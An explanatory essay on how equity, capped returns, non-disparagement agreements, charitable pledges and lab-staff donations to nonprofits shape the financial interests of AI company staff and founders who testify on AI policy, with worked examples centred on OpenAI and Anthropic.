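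Surrendering the shares answered the charge that he backed the bill to enrich Gray Swan, because someone with that motive would more likely have kept them and left the lobbying to others. He acted only after the criticism, so it is less clear that he would have given them up unprompted. The surrender did not address objections to his beliefs and his funders, and people who opposed the bill for other reasons had no cause to change their minds.

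Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his stock would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a warning about Anthropic alone might have helped him slightly by hurting a competitor. But he warned about the whole industry, which makes that motive unlikely. The drawback of resigning, for listeners, is that a former employee's inside knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field.

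### Equity that buys silence

Former staff who keep their equity may have reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Willison quotes the first report on the agreements, by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen one. Acknowledging the agreement's existence would also break it, and employees who refused to sign could lose all their equity, including vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

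Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's account of documents leaked to Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that OpenAI told one who resisted that it could keep him from selling his equity. Sam Altman apologized, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. The leaked documents cast doubt on whether he hadn't known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms, though he may have signed without reading every clause.

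OpenAI changed its policy on May 23, 2024, when it told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," according to a statement quoted by Quartz. Former staff with mutual provisions, in which the company also promised not to criticize them, may still be unable to speak freely.

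These terms made it hard to learn anything from a former employee's silence. Suppose 90% of former employees with serious concerns would have stayed silent to protect their equity, and 98% of those without concerns would have stayed silent anyway. Silence would then be only 1.09 times as likely from someone without concerns, so a senator who noticed that few former staff were complaining should have taken little reassurance from it.

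A private company still has a milder form of this power, because it decides who may join a tender offer. OpenAI has let former staff take part in its recent sales, but a former employee who hopes to sell in the next one may still want to stay on good terms with the company. If the company goes public, this worry ends with the lockup, because she can sell without its permission.

### How a cap changes the payoff

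A capped return is an equity right whose payout stops growing once it reaches a set limit, even if the company's value keeps rising. Below the limit, its owner gains and loses like any other shareholder.

The table shows a $1 million grant with a tenfold cap, so it can never pay more than $10 million. The table assumes she could cash out today.

| Company's growth since the grant | Value without the cap | Value with the cap | Gain from a further 5% rise | Loss from a 5% fall |
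|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | $5 million | $5 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Tenfold | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $500,000 |
| Twentyfold | $20 million | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

After fivefold growth, the cap doesn't affect what she would be paid today, and she has as much reason as an ordinary shareholder to oppose a costly rule. If she can't cash out for years, the cap weakens that reason somewhat, because some of the growth she hopes for may come above the limit. After twentyfold growth, the company would have to lose more than half its value before her payout fell, so she could discuss almost any audit or licensing rule with no stock gains at stake.

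A cap also makes gambles less attractive. Suppose the company has grown tenfold, making her stake worth $10 million, and is considering a risky release that is equally likely to double its value or halve it. Without a cap, her stake would become worth $20 million or $5 million, an average of $12.5 million, so she would gain on average. With the cap, she would get $10 million or $5 million, an average of $7.5 million, so she would lose on average. A witness near her cap has a financial reason to be cautious, which is useful to a committee worried about reckless releases.

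A cap does little until the company has succeeded, and it is measured separately for each hire. If someone joins after the company has grown twentyfold, her tenfold limit starts from the new, higher price. She may therefore have full exposure to the stock while working beside a colleague who has reached the cap and no longer gains from further growth.

### OpenAI's capped-profit structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. Under the terms in OpenAI (2019), the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Employees' returns were also capped, and OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold financial stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with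 the interests of investors and staff.

OpenAI published the 100-fold cap for its first investors but no general figure for staff, whose capped returns came from their profit units. People who followed its job offers in 2023 described a tenfold cap on the units. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, found the terms for employees unclear and cited 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. A cap rising at that rate doubles about every four years, so it would limit only owners whose stakes grew by more than 20% a year.

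In May 2025 OpenAI planned to exchange the profit units for more traditional stock, Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati write in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means*. It completed the change on October 28. Everyone with equity now owns the same kind of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's share price increases more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

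No public evidence shows that the cap ever limited what a member of OpenAI's policy staff could earn, but the company's valuations give a rough idea of who might have reached a tenfold limit. The foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, about 18 times its $27 billion valuation in 2023, though each unit grew less because OpenAI had issued new ones. A policy adviser who received units in early 2023 might have passed a tenfold limit by the time the cap disappeared. One who joined at the $157 billion valuation of late 2024 would have seen roughly threefold growth at most. OpenAI had about 400 staff at the time of the $27 billion sale, according to The Information, so most of its later workforce started at higher prices and was probably well below a tenfold limit.

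Even the tenfold figure is doubtful for the earliest staff. MEXC's *OpenAI Staff Cash Out $6.6 Billion Before IPO* (2026) reports that equity granted seven years before the October 2025 sale had grown more than a hundredfold by then. Staff who held that equity could not have collected that much under a tenfold cap. They may have had higher caps, or OpenAI may have stopped applying the caps before the restructuring was complete.

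The cap lasted only until investors and staff stood to gain a great deal from its removal. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that leading AI companies have tried different legal structures but all end up settling conflicts in favor of financial interest. OpenAI defends the change on the grounds that the nonprofit stayed in control and gained a very valuable stake, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both accounts can be true, but a committee can learn little from a cap about a witness's future interests if her company can lift it later. A cap would be more reliable if lifting it required the consent of someone who would gain nothing from the change.

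### Paying policy staff in cash

A company could avoid most of these problems by paying its policy staff in cash, or in a fund that owns many companies, instead of in its own stock. Suppose a head of policy has $5 million in a fund with 2% of its money in her employer. A rule that cut the employer's share price by 5% would cost her $5,000 through that holding, compared with $250,000 if she owned $5 million of its stock. A rule that hurt the whole industry would cost her more, because the fund would own other AI companies too, but she could choose a fund that excluded them. Cash pay would have to exclude bonuses tied to the company's value, since those would also give staff a financial stake in it.

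OpenAI could easily afford to pay its policy staff in cash instead of stock. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee. For a policy team of 50 earning that average, replacing the stock with cash would cost $75 million a year, about 1% of what OpenAI spent on its August 2026 share purchase.

Recruitment is the harder problem, because candidates want the chance of a much larger gain. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had a reported $232 billion in equity at its listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). A new hire who took $1 million in cash in spring 2026 instead of shares at $58.90 would have missed a gain of about $409,000 by the offering. Companies use stock to compete for staff, and OpenAI dropped its one-year wait before new employees' equity starts to vest (Walker,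 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

However, this competition is most intense for researchers. Many policy staff come from government offices and think tanks, where nobody receives stock, so a large salary might be enough to attract them. Some good candidates would still turn down the job, and a policy team without equity might have less influence inside a company where everyone else has it.

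Labs rarely publish individual contracts, so it is unclear whether any leading lab pays its policy staff this way. The nearest known example is again Hendrycks, who became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023. He told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) described the same arrangement. He could afford this because he had another job, so the arrangement isn't a model for a full-time head of policy.

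Cash pay is also a poor fit for researchers who testify only occasionally. A lab is unlikely to change a scientist's contract because she might brief the Senate once a year, and she may have built up her stake long before anyone asked for her advice. Switching to cash is much easier for policy jobs, particularly for new hires, who have no company stock to give up.

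## Pledges to give the money away

Paying policy staff in cash doesn't remove the founders' conflict of interest, because they already own billions of dollars in stock. Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to give most of theirs to charity. A giving pledge is a promise, which may or may not be legally binding, to donate a share of one's wealth or stock. How much of the conflict it removes depends on whether the donor keeps the pledge and how much she still cares about the money once it belongs to a charity.

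### What the founders promised

Each of Anthropic's seven cofounders has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. The company repeated the pledge in its October filing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offering price, the seven pledges are worth about $112 billion. Jack Clark would give away $16.1 billion and keep $4.0 billion.

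According to Canelakes, the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could drop the pledge without breaking a contract. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

Leaders of other AI companies have made promises too. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and Sam Altman in 2024. Its signatories promise to donate more than half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Altman says he owns no OpenAI stock, so his pledge matters mainly for his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said in 2015 that they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. None of these promises is legally binding either.

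### Promises, donor-advised funds and completed gifts

A founder can do more than promise by moving shares into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. She gives up the shares permanently and usually gets her tax deduction right away. Later she recommends which charities should receive the money. The table shows $1 billion of stock at each stage when the share price rises 5%.

| What the founder has done | Can she take it back? | Rise in her own wealth | Rise in charitable money |
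|---|---|---|---|
| Promised the stock to charity | Yes | $50 million | None yet |
| Put it in a donor-advised fund that keeps the shares | No | $0 | $50 million |
| Put it in a donor-advised fund that has sold the shares | No | $0 | $0 |
| Given it to a charity that has sold the shares | No | $0 | $0 |

An employee who gives her shares away no longer profits from them, but the money for her causes still depends on the share price until someone sells. The sale could be years away, because a donor-advised fund can hold on to stock and, as Canelakes points out, has no annual payout requirement.

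Amodei has already given away 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, which were still in donor-advised funds when Anthropic filed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two contracts among the filing's exhibits that irrevocably give the chief executive the votes of charitable shareholders. Amodei's gift is much better evidence of generosity than the pledge, because he can't undo it. But it is only about 2% of what he would have to give to keep the pledge, though giving away private stock is awkward and the lockup now covers most of the rest.

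Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that a spokesperson said they had moved their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The transfer removes the private gain, but the couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold the stock or how much say the couple have over the money.

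### The staff match and the Public Benefit Fund

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for pledging equity to charity. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share newer staff pledge. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. If those figures are right, roughly two thirds of the pledged stock gets the 3-for-1 match.

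The pledges are small compared with what staff own. At the offering price, the $23 billion in pledges would be worth about $20 billion, or 9% of the $232 billion in equity that staff reportedly held at the listing. The two press estimates may not count the same shares, but a typical employee has probably kept most of her exposure. A committee also can't tell from an employee's participation whether her pledge is binding, because that depends on what she signed.

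The match also dilutes other shareholders' stakes by adding to the number of shares. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a non-cash expense that Anthropic reported to prospective investors before the listing.

Anthropic made a separate commitment in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic rules out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the stock hasn't yet gone to any charity. Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared.

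The fund does very little to reduce what staff stand to gain. If the share price would have risen 50% but the board issues new shares to give the fund its extra 2%, an employee's stake grows by about 47% instead. A capped return can reduce staff gains much more, because it can remove everything above its limit.

It may even give staff who believe in the fund another reason to care about the price. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, which would put the first increase at $124.50 a share, about 13% above the price on December 2. The extra 2% would be worth about $42 billion at that price. A costly new law that held the price at $120 would therefore deprive the fund of the extra 2%, even though the price would be only $4.50 short of the threshold.

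### A formula for the interest that remains

A donor who makes a pledge still has two interests in the share price, one in the stock she will keep and one in the money her causes will get. The following formula illustrates how they add up. It is only an illustration because nobody can measure how much a donor cares about her causes.

*interest per 1% move = 1% of the stake × [(1 − pq) + w·p·q·(1 + m)]*

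Here *p* is the share of her stock she has pledged, and *q* is the chance that she gives it. The match is *m*, which is 3 for a 3-for-1 match and 0 for no match. Finally, *w* is how much she values a dollar for her causes relative to a dollar for herself. If *w* is 0.5, she values $2 for malaria nets as much as $1 in her own account.

The first term, 1 − *pq*, is the part of the stake she can expect to keep. The second is the part she can expect to give, increased by the match and weighted by how much she cares about it. Clark's $20.1 billion stake gives these results for a pledge of 80% with no match:

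| Value of a charitable dollar (*w*) | Interest per 1% move if he is sure to give | If there is a 50% chance he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | $121 million |
| 0.5 | $121 million | $161 million |
| 1 | $201 million | $201 million |

The pledge removes 80% of Clark's interest in the share price if he is certain to give and doesn't care what happens to the money afterward, but none of it if he cares about a charitable dollar as much as about his own. People who found a company partly to do good, and then promise 80% of their stock to charity, are unlikely to have a *w* near zero. The more a founder cares about what the donation will do, the more credit he deserves for the pledge, but the less it reduces his interest in the share price.

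The right value of *q* depends on the question. A committee that wants to know whether Clark is biased should use his own estimate of how likely he is to give, and he may be certain that he will. A skeptic who wants to know how rich he will end up should use her own estimate, which may be much lower.

A matched pledge can increase the donor's interest in the stock price. An Anthropic researcher with $5 million in stock might pledge half of it with a 3-for-1 match. Before the pledge, a 1% rise in the price was worth $50,000 to her. Afterward, the same rise adds $25,000 to the stock she is keeping and $100,000 to the stock going to charity, which is her own $2.5 million plus the company's $7.5 million. If *w* is 0.5, that $100,000 counts as much as $50,000 of her own. Her total interest is then $75,000, or 1.5 times her interest before the pledge.

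This happens whenever *w* × (1 + *m*) is more than 1. With no match, she would have to value a dollar for her causes more than a dollar of her own. With a 1-for-1 match, she only has to value it at more than 50 cents, and with a 3-for-1 match, at more than 25 cents. So a matching program that encourages giving can also strengthen staff's interest in their employer's share price. A charity could solve this by selling the shares as soon as it received them, but the lockup prevents that for most of this stock until spring.

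The formula also counts only the donor's own gift, but an employee who wants more money to go to global health or AI safety presumably cares about her colleagues' gifts as well. At the offering price, the founders' pledges, the staff pledges with their matches, and the Public Benefit Fund add up to about $248 billion. If everyone follows through, a 1% move in the share price changes that total by about $2.5 billion, which is far more than the researcher's own $100,000. An employee who favors the same charities as her colleagues could therefore have much the same charitable interest in the share price even if she owned no stock, and selling her shares or giving them away would not remove it.

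### Whether another billion matters to a billionaire

Some people would say this arithmetic doesn't matter for the founders, because someone with $20 billion can already buy anything he wants and so has no reason to slant his testimony for another billion.

This may be partly right, but if so, the pledge removes very little, because Clark had almost no private interest to begin with. His defenders can argue that money has stopped mattering to him or that he deserves credit for giving up a fortune that did matter, but each argument weakens the other.

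Economists often assume that people care about percentage changes in their wealth. If Clark owns little besides Anthropic stock, a 5% fall in the price costs him 5% of his wealth. After he gives away 80% of his shares, the same fall still costs him 5% of what he has left. On this assumption, the gift cuts his dollar exposure by 80%, but a fall in the price would bother him just as much. Selling half of the remaining shares and buying a broad fund would roughly halve his percentage loss.

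The argument also fails for money that Clark plans to give away. A rich man may run out of things to buy for himself, but poor countries will still need malaria treatment after he has paid for a billion dollars' worth. Suppose a good charity can save a life for $5,000. A law that lowered Anthropic's share price by 5% would take about $800 million from Clark's planned gift, enough to save 160,000 lives. Anyone who took that number seriously would find it harder to support the law than a founder who only wanted to spend the money on himself.

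On the other hand, a person who cares about strangers' lives also cares about the harm that the law is meant to prevent. If Clark thought the law would stop a catastrophe, he should gladly accept having less to give away. A purely selfish shareholder would have no such reason. A charitable interest in the stock is therefore less dangerous than a private one, as long as the donor judges the risks accurately. But the risks of AI are very uncertain, while a fall in the share price is easy to see. A donor could talk herself into a lower estimate of the risks while feeling entirely unselfish.

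### What a pledge tells a listener about motive

Even a pledge that leaves the donor's interest unchanged may tell a committee something about her. Founders who cared only about getting rich would be less likely to promise away 80% of their stock, especially before they could sell it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is part of how the founders think the company should be run. She, Clark and the others had also made the pledge months before the company filed for its listing. Dario Amodei and Clark have both publicly signed a smaller pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

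A revocable pledge is weaker evidence of sincerity than an irrevocable transfer. The pledge brings good publicity now and requires giving up money only years later, if at all, so a cynical founder might make one too. To make an irrevocable transfer, a cynic would have to give up the money.

There is little good evidence on how often rich donors keep such promises. The Giving Pledge doesn't check whether its signatories have kept their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." But he expects more urgency from people who got rich from AI, because they think the technology is about to do enormous good or harm.

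David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they're busy. But he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, since they could hardly leave $14 billion to a child. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, also thinks they will mostly keep their word, though he is a harsh critic of effective altruism, a movement that many of the company's staff take part in. These are informed guesses about seven people, and a committee has no statistics to check them against.

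Giving shares away "in the end" may be too late for a committee, though, because someone who fully intends to give hers away in 2045 will still own them at every hearing until then. Zuckerberg made his promise eleven years ago and still controls Meta.

### Control and status

The Anthropic founders' pledges to give away money don't cover their voting power. Anthropic issued the founders' joint company a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The share has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's filing, so it isn't part of what the founders promised to donate. A founder keeps a say in how the share is voted as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. Sataua calculates that a founder could therefore give away 98% of their stake and still help control the company.

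The trust elects most of the board, which limits this control. Mowshowitz still expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and reads the filing to mean that they and the staff together can overrule the trust. A law that let the government block a new model would reduce the founders' power over their own company even if the share price didn't move. A founder might resent such a law for that reason alone, even if he gave away his stock.

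Large gifts also bring influence and admiration, and both grow with the share price. A founder who gives away $16 billion will have universities, charities and politicians asking for his time. Some gifts may also please the officials who regulate his company. According to the Associated Press, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that at least one Anthropic cofounder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. The cofounder may simply like the program, but a committee would be right to treat a gift to a president's signature policy differently from a gift to a food bank.

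Donors can also use their money to shape AI policy. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and says the policies it supports would bring AI developers more scrutiny. Canelakes rightly counts this as policy spending, not charity. The founders' pledge is less clear about this distinction. Its "philanthropic causes" could include think tanks that write model legislation, which the pledge does not exclude. A founder could therefore keep his promise in full and end up with more influence over AI law than he had as a shareholder.

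### Nonprofits that expect the gifts

Committees often turn to nonprofits for witnesses with no stake in an AI company, but many of those nonprofits may soon depend on money from people who have one. Expected gifts can change what an organization does long before the money arrives, as two examples from outside AI policy show. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz fund, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected much more money for such work, the Associated Press reports. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investments in 2026 to build a supply chain for many more phones, so that it can reach more people if donations surge.

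A nonprofit that works on AI and receives donations from Anthropic staff could have an interest in both the company's share price and the donors' goodwill. If $4 million of its $10 million budget came from staff who give a fixed number of shares each year, a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $400,000, or roughly two or three salaries. If its testimony annoyed those donors, it could lose the whole $4 million. The interest in goodwill is probably more important, and it can affect which groups grow as well as what they say. Even without any threats, if donors prefer groups whose views resemble their own, those groups will hire more people and appear at more hearings.

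Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Funders turn down most applicants, and Coefficient could have had other reasons. It was also funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, which fits poorly with the accusation. Still, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI can't expect much money from people whose wealth depends on that development. Some AI company staff may support such groups anyway, and a nonprofit that relies on their donations is speaking against its own interest when it calls for strict rules.

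The conflict is sharpest for organizations that check the labs' safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Daniela Amodei, then acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic stock could satisfy the policy while getting half its income from Anthropic shareholders.

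Organizations in this field handle the problem in quite different ways:

- METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality.
- Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large labs.
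- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer looked in March 2026.

METR's rule is the safest, but most groups couldn't copy it without giving up a large part of the money available for AI safety. An absolute ban would also make them more dependent on the few big funders that remain. Coefficient Giving has said the field relies too heavily on Coefficient's money. For a group that does basic research and never assesses a particular company, disclosure may well be enough.

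The House form wouldn't reveal any of this, since it asks nonprofits about money from governments but not from AI company staff. Transformer offers a better model. Its article on the coming donations told readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, at the point where the article first discussed that organization. A nonprofit could do the same for a committee in a few lines:

> In the past three years, about [share] of our income came from AI companies, their current or former staff, or funds that those people advise. We own AI company stock worth [range]. We [are / are not] discussing further gifts from these donors. We [do / do not] assess companies in which they own stock.

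The line about further gifts matters most now, because so much of the money hasn't arrived. A group could truthfully report no income from Anthropic's staff in January 2027 while negotiating a $20 million gift for the summer. The group needn't name individual donors, who may have good reasons for privacy. Some gifts from donor-advised funds are anonymous even to the charity that receives them, and the charity should then report how much of its income it can't trace. An organization that reviews a lab's safety tests should refuse untraceable gifts, since it has no other way to be sure that the lab's staff aren't paying for the review.
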